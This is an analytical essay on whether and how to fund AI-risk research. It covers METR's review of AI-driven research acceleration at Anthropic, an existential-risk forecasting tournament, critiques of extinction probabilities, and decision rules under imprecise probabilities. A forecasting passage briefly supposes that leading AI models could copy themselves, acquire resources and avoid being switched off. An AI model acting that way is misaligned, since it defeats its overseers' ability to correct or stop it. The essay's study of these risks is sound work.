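One premise of the forecast is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found this hard to measure. In February, METR (2026) reported that its experiment with software developers had become unreliable because the sample may have left out the developers who gained most from AI and the tasks on which it helped most. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The assessment relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

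Anthropic then gave METR much better access. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews at the company. This took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over the 11 weeks. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

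METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

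The evidence is weaker than that confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

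Anthropic staff gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

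Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others speed up too. His concern is reasonable and resembles Esvelt's about publishing virus genomes. But the redactions leave governments relying on METR's word, and confidential disclosure to a regulator would avoid that problem.

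The investigation also showed that a threshold fixed in advance gives reviewers a specific claim to dispute. Anthropic had set an early-warning level for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may plausibly have crossed that level already. The dispute suggests that the people who set a threshold should not be the only ones to judge whether they have crossed it.

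### The sceptics' evidence

*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how observers draw opposite conclusions from the same use of AI in research. Some see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others compare the tools to spreadsheets, which made office work faster without leading to runaway growth.

The blog Noahpinion collects the main objections. The technologist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short stretches of research at OpenAI, that further gains would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report is evidence against the last claim. But thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. Much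 of the evidence of acceleration comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each gain takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI are becoming harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. METR's findings do not refute them, because a company could double its pace once by giving its researchers better assistants and then stay at the new rate. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

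Funders would therefore learn more from a second measurement than they did from the first. If Anthropic automates much more of its research during 2027 and the pace stays near twice the old rate, the feedback loop is probably weak. If the pace doubles again without a matching increase in computing power, the loop looks much stronger. Anthropic and METR could publish both predictions now, which would give this part of the forecast a deadline, something Omohundro's forecast lacked.

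Noahpinion doubts that the answer would change any decision. Halving the pace of AI progress might delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, which he considers a small gain, and he does not believe that governments could stop progress altogether. He also expects safety researchers to fall behind immediately once an explosion begins. If he is right, only research done beforehand could help, and five more years to do it would be very valuable. The measurements would be of little use only if early research were also bound to fail, which no one has shown.

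## Whether experts' probabilities of human extinction from AI can guide spending

Karnofsky's 10% was the chance of transformative AI, not of disaster. Researchers have published many estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Any of these could be used as the probability p in the first section's arithmetic. But the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and critics argue that governments should not base policy on any of them.

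### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Clancy took the pandemic forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) from this tournament. He treats them as the gold standard but adds that they are not necessarily correct.

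The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Each team of superforecasters later joined a team of experts, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again.

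The organisers could check the short-range forecasts against events, but they couldn't wait until 2100 to check the rest. They used reciprocal scoring for those, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other participants will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this method for questions that are hard to score objectively. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could also earn money for arguments that persuaded others.

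In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The first three rows below give medians. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
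| Middle half of the estimates for AI | 0.25% to 12% | Near zero to 1% |

The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be weak evidence for the lower figure, because survival is only 1.03 times as likely under that figure as under the experts'.

The wording of the question may affect estimates more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring,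 the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen.

Replying to comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to the effect, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the answers 600-fold, far more than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

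### Why debate changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, participants on opposing sides had not materially changed each other's views. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It makes more sense if people look for support for their existing beliefs when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were.

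The debate may also have been poor. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. He also thought 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The experts were therefore unrepresentative of their fields, which probably raised their estimates.

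The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether poor debate explained the disagreement by choosing a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed strongly. It reports their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% for the concerned side and 0.12% for the sceptics. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that each participant spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end, they understood one another's arguments but had hardly moved closer together.

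They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap, which Karger put at about 25 points. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%.

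The two sides agreed on more than those estimates suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned side gave a 40% chance of extinction or a comparably terrible outcome from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the period, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. Their 0.12% estimate covered a narrower set of outcomes, but the difference suggests that they expect most of the danger to come after 2100. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which affects whether to pay for research now or wait.

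### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
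| Score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results favours the experts over the superforecasters by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they may be little stronger as evidence than one result alone. They are also evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only a small part of the dispute about extinction if both sides expect very capable AI this century.

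The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. These were different specialists from the ones who forecast AI, but experts in both fields may expect their own technology to advance quickly.

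Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individually, they did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. This weakens the case for the recommendation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) to score forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead and use the results to decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts. Those scores could still show whom to trust about the pace of AI. The institute can repeat its comparison in 2030, when more questions will be settled.

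### No reference class, no theory and no track record

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is by counting past cases, known as a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

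A forecaster can instead calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain. Its assumptions are much less well supported than those of the asteroid models, and it doesn't address loss of control. The forecaster must also allow for the chance that the theory is wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, no model can provide the probability that it has itself failed.

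That leaves personal judgement, which people normally trust only if the forecaster has a good record. Suppose someone who has predicted elections very accurately says, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Their record would be no reason to believe them, because skill at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction have the same problem, and that such events are also too rare and too distant for forecasts of them to be scored.

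Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those already worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. The usual scoring rules also encourage uncertain forecasters to report the average of the probabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each is to be right. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the right figure is 10%, and a 90% chance that it is almost zero, should report about 1% under these rules. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the median, which is almost zero here, might better represent what this person believes. But the average is the correct number for a cost-benefit calculation, which multiplies the probability by the loss. Reporting a range, or a pair of belief and plausibility measures, would show how uncertain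 the forecaster is.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about rare events with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G also knows these probabilities but never gives a figure below 1%, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

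The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.2% and G says 1%. On average this costs G

(0.01 − 0.002)² = 0.000064

on the Brier score, and about 0.0048 on the logarithmic score. F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, so G's average disadvantage over all events is smaller still. With ε for the 1% floor, it is roughly

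Brier: ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

logarithmic: ε²/4 = 0.000025.

Luck has a far larger effect, typically changing the score on a single event by about 0.5 under the logarithmic rule and 0.2 under the Brier rule. Its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, so the number needed is proportional to the square of the ratio of luck's effect to G's disadvantage. That number therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, it is about 2 billion events for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score, including constant factors.

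Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect G's fault from results, because their example makes the fault unusually hard to find. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to detect the fault under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a probability below 1%.

An evaluator could also ignore the other events and check only the forecasts of 1%. Suppose G gave 1,000 of them and none of the events happened. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of this would be about one in 23,000. Evaluators could collect that many forecasts of rare but ordinary events, such as floods in particular towns, but they would then have to assume that a person who exaggerates the risk of floods also exaggerates the risk of extinction. The lack of a reference class for extinction is therefore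 the serious obstacle, and the enormous numbers in the thought experiment matter little.

### Whether the argument applies to research

Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts in academic work and say these forecasts may also help companies and other private decision makers. They oppose using the numbers in public policy, above all to justify restrictions on AI development, such as limits on releasing open models. Part of their reason is that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They also say the estimates cannot justify drastic policies, among which they include a vast increase in government spending on AI risk.

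They do want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence.

Their criticism is therefore not aimed at private foundations. Publicly funded research is closer to what they criticize, but research doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, so the argument about freedom is much weaker there. Their doubts about the numbers still fully apply, though a funder can tolerate more error in p when buying a study than when buying protection. In the first section's example, the conclusive study is worth about $3.8bn at the superforecasters' 0.38% and $9.7bn at the experts' 3%. Either figure would easily justify a $100m study.

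The weak study is more realistic, and its value depends on which group is right. It is worth about $1.3bn if the probability of extinction is 0.38%, but nothing if it is 3%, because the government should then buy protection whatever the study finds. At the graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million, even the conclusive study is worth only about $33,000. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasters' medians are little more than guesses, a supporter of research needs another reason to think the probability is high enough to justify it. Experiments and incidents involving real AI systems are better evidence for this than another survey.

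The tournament's participants disagreed much less about spending than about probabilities. The organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought AI risk received too little money. These answers are opinions too, but they show that people whose estimates of a danger differ eightfold can still agree on where extra money should go.

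The 22-person study is a stronger argument against research than the essay is. Its participants expected that almost nothing they could learn by 2030 would change their minds, so research might not change their decisions. But research can be worth paying for if it has a small chance of changing p a lot. If protection cost $5bn instead of $10bn, it would be worth buying when p is above 0.5%. At the sceptics' 0.1%, the government wouldn't buy it. If an evaluator then found that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and p rose to 1%, protection would save an average of $5bn after its cost. A test with a 1% chance of this result is therefore worth $50m, even on the sceptics' numbers.

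Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and funders could also choose projects this way. They recommend measuring how AI changes people's work, which would be useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. Theoretical work on controlling a superintelligence might be useful only if AI is a threat, so its supporters would have to give evidence that the danger is real.

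### The replies

An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied that everyone who discusses these risks relies on some estimate, including people who call a risk negligible. Numbers are easier to discuss than words like "negligible", which different people take to mean very different things. Numbers also let others check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but also sees a 1% chance of a major cyberattack by AI and would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. The possibility of that attack alone adds one in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the original estimate, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

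The Metaculus employee also argued that changes in a forecast are informative. The site's users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But that question had a clear answer within about a year, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts that people can check this way. The example therefore doesn't show that changes in an extinction forecast are informative.

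A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it. The reader accepted their test for policies but wanted to add a second, that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom, which is reasonable for restrictions but gives them no reason to reject research.

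Another reader pointed out that a probability of extinction doesn't show what an intervention would achieve. Analysts can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster who gives a low figure may be assuming that safety research will succeed, so cutting the research because of that figure would be a mistake. Funders need to know how much a project would change the probability, which they can't learn from the tournament's headline forecasts.

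Governments face the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls an "evidence dilemma". In a passage quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), it explains that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. It describes the probability of losing control of AI as especially contested and says policymakers should prepare while the likelihood, nature and timing of such a loss are still unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the dilemma again and adds that AI changes quickly while evidence about new risks is often slow to emerge.

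Research offers governments a middle course between restricting AI and waiting, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because the findings may come too late. Governments also can't rely on the companies for evidence. The 2025 edition warns that commercial incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, and it considers evidence from independent evaluators especially valuable.

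Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. They warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some dangers, and that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose 15 regulatory goals for gathering and debating evidence. Such rules could impose costs on companies, so they are not as harmless as a research grant. But governments could also use the information to deal with ordinary harms from AI, so the rules would have a good chance of passing Narayanan and Kapoor's test.

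## Choosing research when experts' probabilities differ more than a hundredfold

Some disagreements about a danger are too wide for an average to be much use. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. These figures are close to those from the 22-person study in the last section. Their average is about 12.6%, but nearly all of that comes from the higher figure, so a funder who used the average would in effect be siding with the concerned group.

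Instead of choosing a single probability, the funder can use a set of probabilities containing every value that is reasonable given the evidence, which here means every value from 0.1% to 25%. The funder then needs a rule for making decisions with a range, and the value of the same study can vary greatly depending on the rule.

### The $10bn example across the range

In the first section's example, protection costs $10bn and prevents a loss of $1,000bn if the danger is real. A conclusive study is worth $0.99bn if the probability of the danger is 0.1%, and $9.9bn if it is 1%. At 25%, the government would buy protection even without the study. The study would lower the expected cost from $10bn to $2.5bn, so it is worth $7.5bn.

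The weak study detects 60% of real dangers and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no danger. It was worth nothing when the probability of danger was 0.1%. It is also worth nothing at 25%, because an all-clear lowers the probability only to 12.9%, and the government still buys.

| Probability that the danger is real | Value of the conclusive study | Value of the weak study |
|---|---|---|
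| 0.1% | $0.99bn | $0 |
| 1% | $9.9bn | $4.95bn |
| 25% | $7.5bn | $0 |

Both studies are worth most at a probability of 1%, so a funder who calculated their value only at the two groups' own figures would underestimate how much they could be worth. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that a conclusive study's value is always lowest at an extreme point of the set (here, one end of the range), though it can be highest anywhere. Weaker studies are less predictable, and Iskandar constructs one that is worth nothing at either end of a range but something in between.

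He suggests comparing the whole range of values with the study's cost. A conclusive study that costs $100m is worth buying at every probability from 0.1% to 25%. The weak study at the same price is worth buying at only some of them, so the case for it depends on assuming a probability that the evidence doesn't settle.

Iskandar applies the test to a treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy, combining sources of evidence in 12 ways and allowing mixtures of them. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient with one standard choice of evidence, but between £84 and £514 over the whole set. Research that costs £50 per patient is therefore worthwhile whichever evidence is used, and research that costs £800 is not. At £250, both the value of doing the research and the choice of treatment depend on which evidence the analyst trusts.

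### Guarding against the worst case

A cautious funder can judge each option by its worst expected result anywhere in the range. Decision theorists call this rule gamma-maximin. In the $10bn example the worst results all occur at 25%:

- no protection: 25% × $1,000bn = $250bn
- protection: $10bn
- a conclusive study, then protection if the danger is real: 25% × $10bn = $2.5bn, plus the price of the study.

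The funder would therefore pay up to $7.5bn for the conclusive study. The weak study is worth nothing to it, because it does better to buy protection whatever the study finds. If it bought protection only after an alarm, it would spend an expected $2.25bn on protection but miss 40% of real dangers, at an expected cost of $100bn.

The weak study would be useful to this funder only if it detected more than about 97% of real dangers. Missed dangers matter far more than false alarms to a funder who acts as if the probability were 25%, whereas the first section found that false alarms do more to spoil a study of a rare danger. A study that detected 98% of real dangers and raised false alarms 5% of the time would be worth at least $470m at every probability in the range. Those rates are a useful target, but they would be hard to verify for a catastrophe that has never happened.

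The rule also gives the most worried experts complete control. If the funder added a forecaster who said 50%, it would value the conclusive study at only $5bn, because it would expect to need the protection more often.

Iskandar shows that a worst-case funder may value information more than anyone with a single probability would. Suppose a correct choice between two options gains $1m, a wrong one loses $1m, and the funder regards every probability from 0 to 100% as reasonable. Conclusive information is worth at most $1m to someone with a single probability. For the worst-case funder, it raises the guaranteed result from a loss of $1m to a gain of $1m, so the funder would pay up to $2m for it. The difference disappears if the funder is willing to choose by tossing a coin, which guarantees an expected result of zero without information.

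### Good's theorem

In 1967, I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

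Suppose a study can have several results E, each with probability P(E), and let V(a | E) be the expected value of option a after result E. Someone who decides without the study has to choose one option for all the results, and can expect at best

max over a of [ΣP(E) × V(a | E)].

Someone who sees the result first can choose the best option each time, and expects

ΣP(E) × [max over a of V(a | E)].

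The second amount can't be smaller than the first, because a person who sees the result can still choose the same option every time. It is larger unless one option is best whatever the study finds.

In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1, so it has an expected value of 1. A person who learns which urn it is before betting will bet only if it is the black one, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

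Good's theorem measures the benefit of new evidence by the decision maker's own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a gain when the decision maker misjudges a study's quality. A government that trusts a faulty study will expect to gain from it, as governments could have from the ozone models. The theorem also assumes that the decision maker has a single probability for each event.

### When free evidence widens the range

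In Bradley and Steele's next example, the two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss again picks the urn, so the probability of drawing black is exactly 50%, and the same bet has an expected value of 1.

Now suppose someone reveals which urn the coin toss selected. Whichever urn it is, it might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 100%. Philosophers call this widening of the range "dilation". The expected value of the bet now runs from −1 to 3, and a person who guards against the worst case will refuse it and get nothing. A worst-case bettor who can foresee this would pay any amount less than 1 not to be told.

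Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they also think it is reasonable to hold a set of probabilities. They therefore prefer a permissive rule, which allows any option unless another is better under every probability in the set. This rule sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and Bradley and Steele report that no other rule for sets of probabilities does better in this respect.

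Iskandar shows how even a worst-case decision maker can avoid the problem. He assumes that people choose a complete plan before they see the evidence. If they are allowed to plan to ignore the result, free information can't have negative value. In the urn example, the bettor can learn which urn it is and bet anyway, which still has an expected value of 1. Information can be harmful if the person must let the result change the decision, and Iskandar gives an example where the loss is half a unit. He thinks research funders are safe because they are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence.

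That may be too optimistic about governments. The bettor who planned to bet anyway will want to back out after learning which urn it is, because the worst case now looks bad. Officials who receive an ambiguous study may likewise abandon a policy that was sensible before they commissioned the study. An AI experiment could have this effect if it revealed a strange new behaviour that might be either a serious warning or harmless. A funder can reduce this risk by recording in advance what it will do if the result is unclear, but it has to follow that plan despite the political reaction to the result.

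### Minimising regret

Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the one a person who knew the truth would have made. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, use it to decide when more data are worth their cost. In their model, a trial estimates a policy's net benefit with a standard error. The policymaker can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for a follow-up trial, and wants to minimize the largest possible expected regret.

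The best rule is to act on an estimate that is far from zero in either direction and to collect more data if it is close to zero. The A-value is the break-even cost of collecting that data. It is higher when the evidence is weaker and when the standard error is larger, because a mistake could then do more harm.

By this rule, the usual standard of statistical significance, that an estimate be about two standard errors from zero, is often too strict. If a follow-up would be as precise as the first trial, the standard is right only if the follow-up costs about 0.15% of one standard error. For a $10m programme whose net benefit has a standard error of $2m, this is $3,000. For a $10bn programme with the same relative uncertainty, it is $3m, which could pay for a real study.

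Epanomeritakis and Viviano applied the rule to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming each programme would cost $10m to roll out. The median break-even cost was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000, because a few programmes had very uncertain effects. A $500,000 follow-up would be worthwhile for only three of the programmes.

They chose regret as their criterion because a rule that guards against the worst outcome would never approve any policy. In their model, the status quo does no harm, while a new policy might. In the $10bn example, the same worst-case rule always favors buying protection, because inaction could be disastrous. The rule's recommendation therefore depends heavily on which harms the analyst includes.

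In the $10bn example, a government that minimises its largest regret also buys protection. Its expected regret is greatest if the probability is 0.1%, because it then has a 99.9% chance of wasting $10bn. It would pay up to $9.99bn for a conclusive study, slightly more than the study is worth at any single probability in the range. It would pay nothing for the weak study, because relying on it could leave an expected regret of almost $100bn if the probability is 25%.

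The A-value is hard to apply to a vague danger because it requires an unbiased first estimate with a known standard error. It also leaves out the benefits lost while the policymaker waits for more data. This omission matters little for a cash-transfer programme that will run for years, but it matters a great deal for a danger that could strike before the follow-up is finished.

### Mogensen's case for a permissive rule

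In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends the maximality rule, the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele prefer, for someone whose evidence is too incomplete for a single probability. If one option is better under some reasonable probabilities and worse under others, the rule permits either choice. Rival rules may require a preference that some of those probabilities don't support.

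In the $10bn example, the maximality rule requires the government to buy the conclusive study if it costs less than $0.99bn, because it then beats both buying protection and doing nothing at every probability in the range. If it costs between $0.99bn and $9.99bn, the government may buy it or not. The rule never requires the weak study, but it lets the government pay up to about $8.6bn for it, though the study is worth at most $4.95bn at any probability in the range. At 0.1%, buying the weak study for $8bn is a slightly smaller mistake than buying $10bn of protection. At 25%, it is a smaller mistake than doing nothing. The rule permits the purchase because neither alternative beats it at every probability.

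Mogensen acknowledges that the maximality rule can permit options that are not best under any probability. A "liberal" rule would exclude them, and would limit the price of the weak study to $4.95bn. He objects that the liberal rule forbids a common and arguably reasonable preference for bets with known odds. It can also forbid one of three options even when it would allow that option in a choice against either of the others alone.

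The permissive rule can also lead someone to pass up a sure gain. Suppose a bet pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a later bet has the opposite terms. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability of the event could be anywhere in a wide range, the rule allows a person to decline each bet in turn. A research funder could reject two complementary projects one after the other in the same way, even though together they were clearly worth funding. The funder can avoid this by judging related projects as a group.

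The worst-case rule handles the two bets correctly, but Mogensen thinks rational people need not be so pessimistic. He concludes that nobody can rule out the maximality rule, and that people should avoid conclusions that conflict with it. Funders can use the maximality rule to identify the few studies that everyone in the dispute should support, but it gives them almost no help in choosing among the rest.

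### Belief and plausibility

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Lohn proposes reporting two other numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between the two represents ignorance.

He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6. At most four sides can have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. All three numbers are reasonable answers to different questions.

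Lohn records such a judgement as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three add up to one, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

The concerned group's 25% could come from different triplets. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, so the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%. The two groups might have the same belief in catastrophe. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] share a belief of 0.0005 but give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, so the groups' only disagreement could be about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown.

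The ignorance figure is the most useful part for a research funder. A 25% estimate based on almost no evidence should change easily when evidence arrives, as Askell argues about estimates with low resilience. Two experts could therefore report the same probability but give a funder quite different reasons to pay for a study.

The triplets are less useful for calculating what the study is worth. If the funder treated 0.1% and 99.7% as the limits of the probability, the conclusive study would be worth as little as $30m at the upper limit, because the government would almost certainly need the protection anyway. The $100m study would then be worth buying at only some of the probabilities in the range. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst combines conflicting expert judgments.

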